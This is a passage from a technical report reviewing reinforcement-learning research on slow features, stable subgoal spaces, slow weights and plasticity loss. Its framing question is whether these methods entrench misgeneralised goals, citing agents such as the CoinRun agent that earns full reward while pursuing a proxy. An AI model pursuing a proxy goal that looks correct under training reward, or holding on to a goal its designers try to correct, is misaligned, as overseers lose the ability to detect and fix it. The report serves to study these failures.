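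In practice, the agent would struggle to benefit from this. It would visit the rightmost state only about once every 100 million steps, so it would have almost no data to learn the features there or the new reward. Its old goal could persist only because it never went far enough to find that the reward had moved. More exploration would help, and would also make the features more even.

None of these studies tests for goal misgeneralisation, but a small change to the star maze experiment in which the cube was always in one arm would make it such a test. The SFA agent turned towards the correct arm even when it couldn't see the cube, so it had learned to go to a place. The convolutional agent walked to the cube when the cube was in view and otherwise went in circles. If the cube were moved to another arm after training, the SFA agent might well go to the empty one, much as the CoinRun agent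 ran past the coin.

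## Experiments on agents that choose subgoals in a slow space

In the star maze and fish tank experiments, the slow features described the world, and the agent's goal was encoded in the weights it learned on top of them. Other agents represent their goals explicitly as points in a latent space, so forcing these representations to change slowly can affect the goals directly.

### Subgoals as points in a latent space

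*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* divides an agent into two policies that work at different speeds. Every c steps, the high-level policy looks at the state and chooses a subgoal g, which is a point in the latent space. For the next c steps, the low-level policy chooses actions to get there. An encoder φ gives each state a position in the same space, and the low-level policy's reward at each step is

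−‖φ(s(t+1)) − g‖

The low-level policy gets the most reward by reaching a state that the encoder maps to the subgoal. The high-level policy receives the sum of the environment's rewards over the c steps.

Most of the experiments use the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors that walks through mazes. In a typical setup, an episode lasts 500 steps and c is 50, so the high-level policy chooses where to go ten times, while the low-level policy chooses how to move the legs 500 times.

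The subgoal is a slow goal variable by construction, because the agent can't change it between choices. If something makes the current subgoal wrong at a random moment, an agent that chooses every 50 steps (c = 50) will keep pursuing it for about 25 more steps on average.

The encoder also limits which subgoals the high-level policy can express. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this limit as the largest gap in value between the best possible policy and the best policy that acts through subgoals. For the simplest case, where the high-level policy chooses a subgoal at every step, they proved that the gap is at most a constant times ε if, for every action, some subgoal produces the same next state to within an error of ε. The encoder can discard a lot of information and still meet this condition, but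 if it discarded the position of a robot's arm, the high-level policy could not choose raising the arm as a subgoal.

### A loss that compares three moments

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, introduced LESSON, which trains the encoder to be slow while both policies are still learning. They reasoned that a policy that acts rarely should choose among things that change slowly. LESSON's loss compares a state with the next one and with the one c steps later:

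‖φ(s(t)) − φ(s(t+1))‖² + max(0, m − ‖φ(s(t)) − φ(s(t+c))‖²)

The first term is the usual slowness penalty. The second is the margin term that contrastive losses use to prevent collapse, applied here to states c steps apart.

When c = 20 and the encoder has one output that moves steadily by v per step, the loss is v² + max(0, m − 400v²), which has a minimum of m/400.

| What the output encodes | Average loss |
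|---|---|
| Nothing (it is constant) | m |
| Something fixed during each episode | m |
| Fresh noise at every step | at least m |
| Something that moves steadily, at the best scale | m/400 |

Noise does badly on this loss because it changes as much in one step as in twenty, so encoding it raises the first term by as much as it lowers the second. Encoding something fixed during an episode, like the backgrounds the JEPAs learned to encode, does no better than a constant. The robot's position suits the loss very well because it changes little in one step but a lot in twenty.

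LESSON's loss would discard information about the lamp that indicates the rewarded door, as would a contrastive loss whose negatives come from the same video. This does less harm in LESSON because the high-level policy receives the full state and can still use the lamp to choose where to send the robot.

### Why slow subgoals widen exploration

Li and colleagues also proved a theorem about exploration. Suppose you build the subgoal space by picking k of the state's features. Under the following assumptions, the k slowest features give the widest exploration:

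- The environment is deterministic.
- The features are independent of one another.
- Over c steps, feature i can move at most rᵢ in either direction, and rᵢ is smaller for slower features.
- Each subgoal lies within a distance r_g of the current state along every chosen feature.

The proof also assumes that there is no reward yet, so the high-level policy picks subgoals at random, and that the low-level policy already gets as close to each subgoal as possible.

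The argument is based on comparing how far a feature moves in c steps with and without subgoals for it. Without them, its movement is uniformly distributed between −rᵢ and rᵢ, with variance rᵢ²/3. With them, the agent heads for a random point up to r_g away. For a slow feature, most of these points are out of reach, so the agent usually goes as far as it can and the variance rises to rᵢ² − 2rᵢ³/(3r_g). For a feature that can move further than r_g, the subgoals limit its movement and the variance falls to r_g²/3. The table gives examples for r_g = 10.

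| Furthest the feature can move in c steps | Variance without subgoals | Variance with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 29.9 |
| 20 | 133 | 33.3 |

Li and colleagues measure exploration by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a very broad target distribution and the distribution of states the agent reaches. When the target is broad enough, the part of this measure that matters most is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the features, so the least explored feature contributes most. Setting subgoals for the slowest feature in the table lowers this sum by 1.93, while setting them for the middle feature lowers it by 0.013 and setting them for the fastest raises it.

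A robot that moves its legs at random bends its joints in all sorts of ways but barely moves from where it started. With a position as its subgoal, it keeps going in one direction long enough to cover some distance.

The assumptions are strong. A real robot's position isn't independent of its legs, because its legs move it. The proof also assumes the agent can control every feature, so it doesn't cover slow things the agent can't affect, such as a shadow drifting across the floor. The measure doesn't include reward, so although the theorem gives a reason to expect the agent to travel widely, it leaves open whether the agent will travel towards anything its designers want.

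### What LESSON achieved

In the first test, which followed the theory closely, the agent moved without reward along a chain of 64 states numbered in binary. The lowest binary digit flips at every move, while the highest changes only halfway along. With a one-dimensional subgoal space, LESSON covered the chain fastest. Subgoals based on the lowest digit were slowest, and those based on a randomly chosen digit were in between.

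In Ant Maze, where the robot has to walk around a U-shaped corridor, LESSON reached a 100% success rate after 1.5 million training steps, more than twice as fast as the method that Nachum and colleagues developed from their theorem. LESSON also did well when a small top-down image replaced the robot's coordinates.

In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the robot and the target. If the robot walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into its own path and can't get past. A standard agent without subgoals usually did this, because the reward rose as it got closer to the target. LESSON's agent went left, pushed the block to the right and then walked through. Its subgoal space closely resembled a map of the robot's position. The subgoals didn't need to include the block's position, because the robot could move the block just by walking to the right places.

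Li and colleagues then transferred the encoder and the low-level policy to new tasks for the same robot, for example from Ant Push to a four-room maze. They restarted the high-level policy from random weights and trained all the parts further. These agents learned faster and reached higher success rates than agents trained from scratch, so what the robot had learned about getting to places was useful for a task with a different destination.

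### The same subgoal comes to mean something else

LESSON's encoder keeps changing throughout training, and its loss depends only on distances between latents, so the loss doesn't hold the space in place. If the whole space rotated by a quarter turn, the loss would stay the same, but a subgoal that used to mean "go north" might now mean "go east". The high-level policy would then keep choosing that subgoal because it had led to reward before, and the low-level policy would be rewarded for going east instead of north.

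Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed something like this in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, where they trained an encoder with LESSON's type of loss on images of the U-shaped maze. The best subgoal from the starting position lay above it in the latent space after 250,000 steps, but to its right after 650,000, although the maze was the same.

Slowness within an episode therefore doesn't make the representation stable across training. At any point in training, neighbouring states still had neighbouring latents, so the features were slow in the ordinary sense. But the encoder itself changed during training, so the agent had slow features without what this report calls slow weights.

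The movement also disrupted exploration. The agent counted its visits to each part of the latent space to seek out unfamiliar parts. When the encoder changed, the old counts applied to different places. At the edge of the explored area, the counts did not rise no matter how often the agent went there.

### Anchoring what already fits

The remedy, which the researchers named HESS, adds a penalty for moving a state's latent away from where the previous encoder put it:

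average of λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

HESS sets the weight λ(s) separately for each state. Before each update, it ranks the stored examples by slowness loss and gives the 30% with the lowest loss a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of zero. Training also samples high-loss examples more often. When the robot reaches a new part of the maze, the encoder can learn to represent it without rearranging the parts it already represents well.

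With the anchor, the latents for the start of the maze hardly moved between 250,000 steps and the end of training. Removing the anchor reduced success mainly in tasks with image inputs. It made much less difference when the encoder received coordinates directly, because the encoder then generalised well without it.

Too much stability had a cost as well:

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
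| Anchoring a much larger share of the examples | Slightly worse learning |
| Anchoring every state, with a weight that falls gradually as its loss rises | Slightly worse than the all-or-nothing rule |
| Updating the encoder every 50 episodes instead of every 100 | Slightly worse, because the space was less stable |
| Updating the encoder every 500 episodes | Hardly ever learned the image version of Ant Maze |

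LESSON had shown the same drawback in a simpler way. Freezing the encoder after 200,000, 350,000, 500,000 or 1 million steps made the agent do worse than letting the encoder keep learning.

Selective anchoring beat broader anchoring, though by small margins. The HESS experiments didn't include an anchor with the same weight on every state, which would have been the cleanest comparison. A separate group, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), provides some support. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs*, they used a similar anchor in another system and again settled on 30%. A larger share interfered with learning, and a smaller one gave less stability. They also saw LESSON's success on Ant Push rise early in training and then drop. They attribute the drop to unstable subgoals, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by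 adding only the anchor to LESSON.

The selection rule in HESS is the most useful idea here for the larger question of goal stability. HESS anchors the latents that are probably right, which it can identify because the slowness loss measures how well each latent fits. A similar anchor for an agent's goal would need a measure of how well the goal matches what the designers want. Training reward is not a sufficient measure, since the CoinRun agent earned full reward while pursuing the wrong goal.

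### Treating the subgoal space as uncertain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, took a different approach, called HLPS. It treats the encoder's output for each state as a noisy measurement of that state's true position in the subgoal space. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of smooth functions, then estimates the true positions by assuming that similar states have similar ones. If D is the distance between two states and ℓ is a length that the model learns, the assumed correlation between their positions is

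(1 + √3D/ℓ) exp(−√3D/ℓ)

This is 0.48 when D = ℓ and 0.03 when D = 3ℓ. An odd output for one state has less effect because the estimate also draws on the states around it. The training loss still pulls successive states together and separates states that are many steps apart, so the space remains slow.

Wang and colleagues compared HLPS with HESS and LESSON in mazes where random noise disturbed the robot's position and the robot earned a reward only for reaching the target. The table gives success rates after 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. In Ant Fall, the robot must push a block into a gap and walk across it.

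| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| Ant Push | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| Ant Fall | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| Four rooms | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Ant Fall, from images | 74% | 30% | 32% |
| Four rooms, from images | 57% | 42% | 21% |

Despite its anchor, HESS did much worse than LESSON on Ant Fall. Wang and colleagues found that HESS's subgoal space still changed dramatically in this task, so its visit counts led the robot towards subgoals it couldn't reach. The anchor evidently reduces how much the subgoal space changes in some tasks, but doesn't prevent change in all of them.

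In plots of the same task, the HLPS space did not change significantly after 5 million steps. Wang and colleagues don't report a number for how much the space changed, so it's hard to tell how much of the higher success came from stability and how much from handling noise better.

A perfectly stable subgoal space isn't enough for success either. In noise-free versions of the mazes, Wang and colleagues also tested an agent whose subgoals were the robot's coordinates, which never change their meaning. It succeeded 64% of the time in Ant Maze and 28% in Ant Fall, compared with 89% and 54% for LESSON, whose subgoal space changes.

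Subgoal representations sometimes move because the encoder is learning. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) added a graph of connections between states to HLPS. After 2,000 episodes of Ant Maze, the subgoals formed a few separate chains. By 6,000 episodes they had spread out evenly, which suggests that the encoder had learned how the parts of the maze connect. Constraining the representations enough to preserve the early chains would have prevented this improvement.

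### When the subgoal stays put but its effect changes

Even in a fixed space, the same subgoal can have different results as training goes on, because the low-level policy is still learning. A robot given a subgoal on the far side of a gap might fall in early in training but cross safely later. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025) therefore train the high-level policy to propose subgoals that suit the current low-level policy. They relabel old experience with the subgoals that would have led the current low-level policy to take the same actions.

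*S3* (stable subgoal selection; Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) instead encourages the high-level policy to choose subgoals with predictable results. A network learns to predict the range of states the robot might be in c steps after receiving a subgoal, and S3 penalises subgoals for which this range is wide. For example, if the robot sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the junction is the better subgoal.

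The penalty enters the reward as a difference between successive values,

γΦ(next state and subgoal) − Φ(current state and subgoal)

where Φ is minus a constant times the predicted variance. Over an episode, each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so apart from the first and last they cancel after discounting. Srivastava and Jerath chose this form so that the penalty would speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

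They compared S3 with two earlier methods, HIRO and HRAC, over five runs of 5 million steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

S3's only clear gain was on Ant Fall, where a small error can drop the block permanently in the wrong place. Its subgoals are ordinary states rather than points in a slow latent space, so this result supports predictable subgoals, not slow ones. Srivastava and Jerath didn't compare S3 with LESSON, HESS or HLPS.

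### Planning in a slow space that no longer moves

A simple way to stop subgoals from changing meaning is to finish training the encoder before using it. Zhang and colleagues do this with stacked JEPAs. The highest level plans a route to the goal in its own latent space, and the first state on that route becomes the subgoal for the level below. On a visual version of the ant maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and needed less computation.

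Part of this gain came from dividing a long task into shorter ones. But the three-level planner succeeded only about half as often when all its levels shared one latent space, so the slower spaces helped too. Slower spaces alone weren't enough, since a single-level planner that measured its distance to the goal in the slowest space of the same model succeeded 22% of the time.

The higher levels lose detail about the robot's legs, which helps when the goal is a place. If the goal were to stand in that place with one leg raised, the planner would be little more likely to choose the right pose than any other. A slow goal space can thus replace the intended goal with a simpler one, and planning well in that space wouldn't correct the mistake.

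### Stable means and untested ends

In LESSON, HESS, HLPS and S3, the subgoals are a means of earning the environment's reward. The reward stays the same throughout training, and the high-level policy learns from it directly. A more stable subgoal space makes it easier to learn how to earn that reward, but it doesn't affect whether the agent has learned to pursue what the reward was meant to encourage. An agent pursuing the wrong goal would benefit just as much from reliable subgoals.

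Some of the tests couldn't have revealed that an agent had learned the wrong destination. In the HESS version of Ant Maze, the robot always started at (0, 0) and the target was always at (0, 8), in both training and evaluation. The agent could observe the target's coordinates, but a policy that ignored them and always went to (0, 8) would have scored just as well. Testing a CoinRun agent with the coin still against the wall has the same flaw. LESSON trained with random targets, which makes such a policy less likely, but its evaluation used one fixed target and didn't put the target in conflict with any other cue.

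The transfer experiments come closest to testing what happens when an agent's final goal changes. They offer mild evidence against entrenchment, because the encoder and the low-level policy remained useful after the destination changed. But the researchers had discarded the old high-level policy, which chose where to go. Testing whether stable subgoals make an old destination harder to unlearn would require keeping that policy, moving the target and comparing how quickly agents with and without the anchor adapt.

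## Experiments on slow weights and goals learned early in training

Testing whether an early goal is hard to unlearn requires keeping the trained policy, changing the goal and training again. Brown and Young trained maze agents this way without a slowness penalty, so their results show how far early goals persist in ordinary training.

### Maze agents with two goals in turn

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls and one goal object. The object is black, red or blue, and it is a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze, earns 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained them for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage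 agents, or 108 agents including the original 12.

The test mazes were the 276 two-object pairings described earlier, some of which contained green objects or two new shapes. Fitted scores predicted about 90% of the agents' choices, excluding near-ties. That average also includes 190 other agents that trained with an unrewarded second object in some mazes.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.

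Agents trained in two stages kept values from the first stage after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses, but it still valued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The other two-stage agents showed the same pattern, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

A feature shared by two goals also blocked learning about the new goal's other feature. When an agent moved from a red diamond to a red cross, it valued red more than before but learned to value crosses much less than an agent that started with the red cross did, because red was already enough to find the new goal. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

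These agents could learn the second task. Their reward often fell when the goal changed, but it recovered quickly. In some cases it never fell, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Someone looking only at reward in the second stage could not have told that the agent still sought diamonds.

This is a mild form of entrenchment, though. The old goal object never appeared in the second stage of training, so the agent could not learn that pursuing it no longer earned reward.

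### How the values add up

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w. A matrix S turns w into a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent reaches an object on its own in a maze is

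1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

Simulated training adjusts w to raise the probability of reaching the goal. An extra term, with weight τ, rewards some randomness and keeps the probability below 1. Training stops changing w when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value stops at 1.43, where the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

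If each stage runs until then, the value of a feature f changes by

(1/τ − v) × K(f, g) / K(g, g)

where g is the goal, v is its value at the start of the stage, and K = SSᵀ measures similarity. The model thus divides the gap between the goal's current value and 1.43 among the features according to how similar they are to the goal. Blocking follows because earlier training on a shared feature narrows the gap, leaving less for the new feature to gain. Old values persist because features unlike the new goal hardly change.

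Brown and Young's fitted numbers let us follow an agent from a red diamond to a red cross. The red diamond starts at −1.76, so the gap is 3.19. Red's similarity to the red diamond is 4.87, and the red diamond's similarity to itself is 8.72, so red's value rises by 3.19 × 4.87/8.72 = 1.78.

| | Before training | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
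| Red | −1.11 | 0.67 | 1.15 | −0.19 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.71 | 0.28 | 1.63 |
| Red cross in total | −1.38 | −0.04 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The agent with the earlier training starts the second stage with a gap of 1.47, compared with 2.82 for the fresh agent. Its value for crosses rises by 0.99, compared with 1.90.

Both agents finish with the same value for the red cross, so they perform equally well in mazes that contain nothing else. In a maze with a red cross and a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent with the earlier training will choose its old goal 61% of the times it goes to either object. The figure for the fresh agent is 9%. These are predictions rather than measurements, but they show how an agent can learn a new task completely and still prefer the old goal.

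Further training might correct the old preference if the maze contains an unrewarded red diamond as well as the red cross. In the model, the first update then lowers the value of diamonds, raises that of crosses and leaves that of red almost unchanged. The old preference had lasted because nothing in training reduced it.

When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent favoured 87.7% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3% of the time, so earlier training clearly mattered. But a version that used both stages without their order was right 87.1% of the time. This suggests that early training mattered mostly because it was part of the training, and that coming first made only a small difference. Each agent had a single random seed, and all of them used the same learning algorithm and kind of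 network.

### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

In other systems, early experience matters a good deal. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) described a tendency of agents to rely on early experience and ignore useful evidence that arrives later. The paper traced this *primacy bias* to training on a dataset that grows as the agent acts.

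Such a dataset can favour early experience. Suppose an agent stores every experience and learns from one random stored experience per step. After N steps, it will have used the experience from step i about ln(N/i) times. After a million steps, it will have used the experience from step 1,000 about 6.9 times and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Nikishin and colleagues found that excessive updates during the first 100 steps harmed an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of steps. They addressed this by periodically resetting part of the agent's network, which consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated robots.

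Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied a broader problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, where a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. They trained image classifiers on a long series of equally hard tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

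They also trained an ant-like robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed abruptly every 2 million steps. A standard agent did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and most units in its network became inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and so did *continual backpropagation*, which keeps giving new random weights to a few little-used units.

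Losing plasticity is different from having an entrenched goal. An agent that can't learn may become incompetent, as the ant did, whereas Brown and Young's agents learned their second goal quickly and kept valuing the first. Loss of plasticity would still make a wrong goal harder to correct, because the agent has to learn any correction.

The survey lists inactive units, growing weights and features that become redundant as separate mechanisms of plasticity loss, which don't always occur together. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause remains unknown. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) examined the family of algorithms that Brown and Young used, which learn only from recent experience. They found that plasticity loss was widespread when the environment changed, even though these algorithms keep no store of old experience.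 Several remedies developed for other settings failed or did harm, but methods that regenerate parts of the network worked consistently.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated bodies to walk or run with noisy observations. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and the overall advantage of resetting grew with the noise. Plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest conditions, however, the main problem was that the agent's estimates of future reward became unstable, a different failure from gradual loss of plasticity.

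Slowing a network's changes can leave it more able to learn, because some of those changes are interference rather than learning. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that reducing *churn*, the variation in a network's outputs that each batch of training data causes, improved continual learning on several groups of tasks. They also found that churn grew worse as networks lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

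A network can also change slowly without any penalty. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a classifier on handwritten digits with unequal frequencies. In one version, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then continued training with a reward for correct answers. The more unequal the first dataset, the fewer weights changed in the second stage and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Training mainly on rare digits helped at first, but the network later started to forget the common ones.

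They call this *lazy* learning, in which a network fits new data mostly with the features it already has. They also found signs of it in language models trained to reason. If the existing features represent a proxy well and the intended goal poorly, lazy learning might similarly delay correction. This is an inference, since they measured accuracy rather than goals.

### Holding weights in place

Researchers sometimes slow weights on purpose so that a network doesn't forget earlier tasks. *Elastic weight consolidation* adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

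Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its earlier value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was, based on the squared gradients of the loss. The penalty holds important weights close to their earlier values and lets the rest change freely.

The penalty's effect is easy to calculate for one weight. Suppose the loss on a new task is (h/2)(θ − b)², so training on that task alone would move the weight from θ* to b. With the penalty, the weight moves only a fraction h/(h + λF) of that distance. If λF is nine times h, it moves 10% of the way, and further training moves it no further while θ* stays fixed. A lower learning rate constrains the weight less, because it slows the weight but doesn't change where it ends up.

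The same difference appears if one adds an anchor to Brown and Young's model. A lower learning rate leaves the final values in the table unchanged, provided the second stage still runs to convergence. But if the second stage also includes a penalty of half the squared distance between w and its value after the first stage, the agent reaches the red cross 71% of the time instead of 81%, and it prefers the old red diamond to the red cross 69% of the time instead of 61%. This is an inference from the model with an arbitrarily chosen penalty, and no one has tested it on the maze agents, but it gives a reason to expect anchored weights to worsen the entrenchment that Brown and Young saw.

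The importance weights wouldn't prevent this, because they protect whatever the earlier training loss depended on, including a proxy if the agent earned its reward by pursuing one.

### Fast and slow copies of what the agent predicts

An alternative is to slow changes to the agent's knowledge of the world while leaving its goal free to change. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested a method close to this in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*.

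It uses *successor features*, which separate an agent's predictions from its rewards. Each state has a list of features φ, and the reward is their weighted sum, φ·w. The successor features ψ of an action are the features the agent expects to encounter after taking it, with later ones discounted:

ψ = average of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

The value of the action is then ψ·w. Suppose one feature marks a green box and another a yellow box. Turning left has ψ = (0.9, 0), because it usually leads to the green box, and turning right has ψ = (0, 0.8). If the reward is 1 for green and −1 for yellow, then w = (1, −1), and the actions are worth 0.9 and −0.8. If the rewards are reversed, w becomes (−1, 1), and the values become −0.9 and 0.8. The agent should now turn right, although its knowledge of where each turn leads hasn't changed.

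Real agents separate the two less cleanly. Successor features depend on how the agent behaves after its first action, so an agent that has always gone to the green box may be poor at predicting what happens on the way to the yellow one. Chua and colleagues' agent also learned φ, ψ and w together, so none of its ten features had to correspond to a particular box.

To slow the successor features, they adapted a model of how synapses store memories. The agent keeps a chain of copies of the network that computes ψ. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours:

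change in copy k = (1/Cₖ) [gₖ₋₁(copy k−1 − copy k) + gₖ(copy k+1 − copy k)]

The model is like a row of beakers joined by tubes, where C is the size of a beaker and g is the width of the tube to the next one. The beakers get larger along the row and the tubes get narrower. In the version Chua and colleagues analyse, each beaker is twice as large as the last and each tube is half as wide, so the exchange rate falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step.

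In that version, if a weight in the first copy is 8 units above the same weight in the second, one exchange lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 0.5. A brief change in the first copy therefore fades, while a lasting one gradually spreads down the chain. Unlike a fixed anchor, the slow copies eventually follow the fast one.

### When the body changes gradually

Chua and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies that had to walk or run forwards: a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Every ten episodes, the body's mass changed slightly, following a noisy wave. They compared the chain and elastic weight consolidation with two ways of restoring plasticity: continual backpropagation, and renewing the network's last layer once, halfway through training.

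Both stabilising methods did better than both plasticity methods, and the chain did better than elastic weight consolidation. Continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on the unmodified agent, and its performance collapsed with the humanoid. Chains with six or more copies worked better than chains with three. The other agents still did worse than the chain, even with larger networks.

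Slowing the successor features usually worked better than slowing a network that estimates value directly. The advantage was largest when the mass changed a lot. Slowing the value estimates worked best when the changes were mild, and also for the two most complex bodies when the changes didn't follow a repeating pattern.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty under gradual change is instability rather than a lack of plasticity. This needn't contradict Dohare and colleagues, whose robot faced abrupt changes and used a different learning algorithm. In Chua and colleagues' main experiments, the mass kept returning to earlier values, so old knowledge became useful again. They also renewed the last layer only once, which is a weaker remedy than the repeated resets that Nikishin and colleagues used, and they judged plasticity from performance rather than measuring it directly.

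The reward for moving forwards never changed in these experiments, so the agent had no wrong goal to hold on to. The experiments therefore show the benefits of stability when entrenchment could do no harm.

### When the rewards reverse

In another of their experiments, the agent's first goal does become wrong. The agent moves through four rooms with slippery floors, where a random action sometimes replaces the one it chose. The chance of slipping varies gradually between 0 and 45%. In the first task, the green box gives a reward of 1 and the yellow box gives −1. After 5 million frames, the rewards reverse, so an agent that still goes to the green box gets −1 each time. The agent goes through both tasks twice, so the rewards reverse three times.

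The stabilising methods again beat renewing the last layer, and slowing the successor features gave the best results overall. On its face, this is evidence that slow weights don't have to entrench an old goal, even one that has become harmful.

However, the advantage of slow successor features appeared mainly on the second exposure to the tasks. By then, each reversal brought back a goal the agent had already learned, so a slow copy that retained something from the earlier exposure would help. The first reversal is closer to correcting a misaligned agent, where the designers want the old goal to disappear permanently. Retaining that memory might make an unwanted goal easier to revive, though this is an inference. Chua and colleagues measured average reward and the number of steps needed to reach good performance. Counting how often the agent kept going to the old box after the first reversal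 would measure entrenchment directly.

The reward weights w were also outside the slow chain. In the four rooms, where w had to reverse, its learning rate was 0.001. With three of the four simulated bodies, where the reward never changed, Chua and colleagues used rates between a hundred thousand and a million times lower, and found that a lower rate for w generally helped there. The agent's predictions therefore changed slowly in both settings, but its goal could change relatively freely when the reward changed and was nearly fixed when it didn't.

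This suggests it would be sensible to slow changes to the agent's knowledge while keeping its goals open to correction. The experiment doesn't prove that separating the two was responsible for the result, though. Chua and colleagues also applied the chain to ordinary value estimates, which mix predictions with rewards, and that agent still beat the one with a renewed last layer. Varying the learning rate of w alone in the four rooms would be a cleaner test.

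### Changing the situations instead of the weights

A more direct remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to train on situations that separate the intended goal from its proxies. But such situations may be rare, and the designers may not know what they look like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this with *minimax regret*.

An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Standard training reduces average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training has an adversary choose the mix that gives the current policy the most regret, and trains the policy to minimize that regret. If the policy ignores the coin in CoinRun, the adversary should pick levels where the coin is away from its usual place.

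They proved that when the agent can see everything about the level it is in, a policy within ε of the best on this objective falls short by at most ε on average in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. With ε = 0.01, the average shortfall is at most 0.01, whereas a policy that passed standard training in the earlier example could fall short by more than 0.45.

The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated with two methods. One stores and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also edits those levels to make new ones. In a maze where cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Standard training needed about 10%. The most advanced version, which edited levels and was given the best possible score for each one, worked in all three games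 even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

Estimating regret without that knowledge was harder. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the editing method did worse than standard training when it had to infer the best possible score from past attempts. If no attempt at a level has gone well, its regret seems low, so the adversary is unlikely to choose it. Replaying the original levels can't help if none of them separate the goals, and editing can help only if the edits can create levels that do. The designers also have to provide the right reward in those unusual levels, which they may not have anticipated.

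Minimax regret is a useful baseline for any slowness method. A slowness penalty doesn't change the mix of training levels, so if the intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward on all of them, the penalty can only affect which is easier for the network to learn. Minimax regret training searches for levels where the proxy earns less. The two methods might also conflict, because an agent whose slow weights have already preserved a proxy would probably need more of these levels to unlearn it, though this too is an inference.

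### No direct test so far

A search of the literature in late 2026 found no experiment that adds a slowness penalty to an agent's training and measures goal misgeneralisation. The closest studies tested a similar intervention or measured a different outcome.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) reports no improvement from adding the standard slowness penalty to a planning system. Because the experiment tested planning, it doesn't show whether the penalty changes which of two conflicting goals an agent pursues.

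*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises changes in an agent's actions rather than its latents. The penalty starts weak and steadily increases, so the agent is freer to discover rewarding behaviour early on. A similar schedule might reduce the risk that a slowness penalty fixes the first goal an agent happens to learn. But if the agent settles on a proxy goal while the penalty is weak, strengthening the penalty later could make that goal harder to remove.

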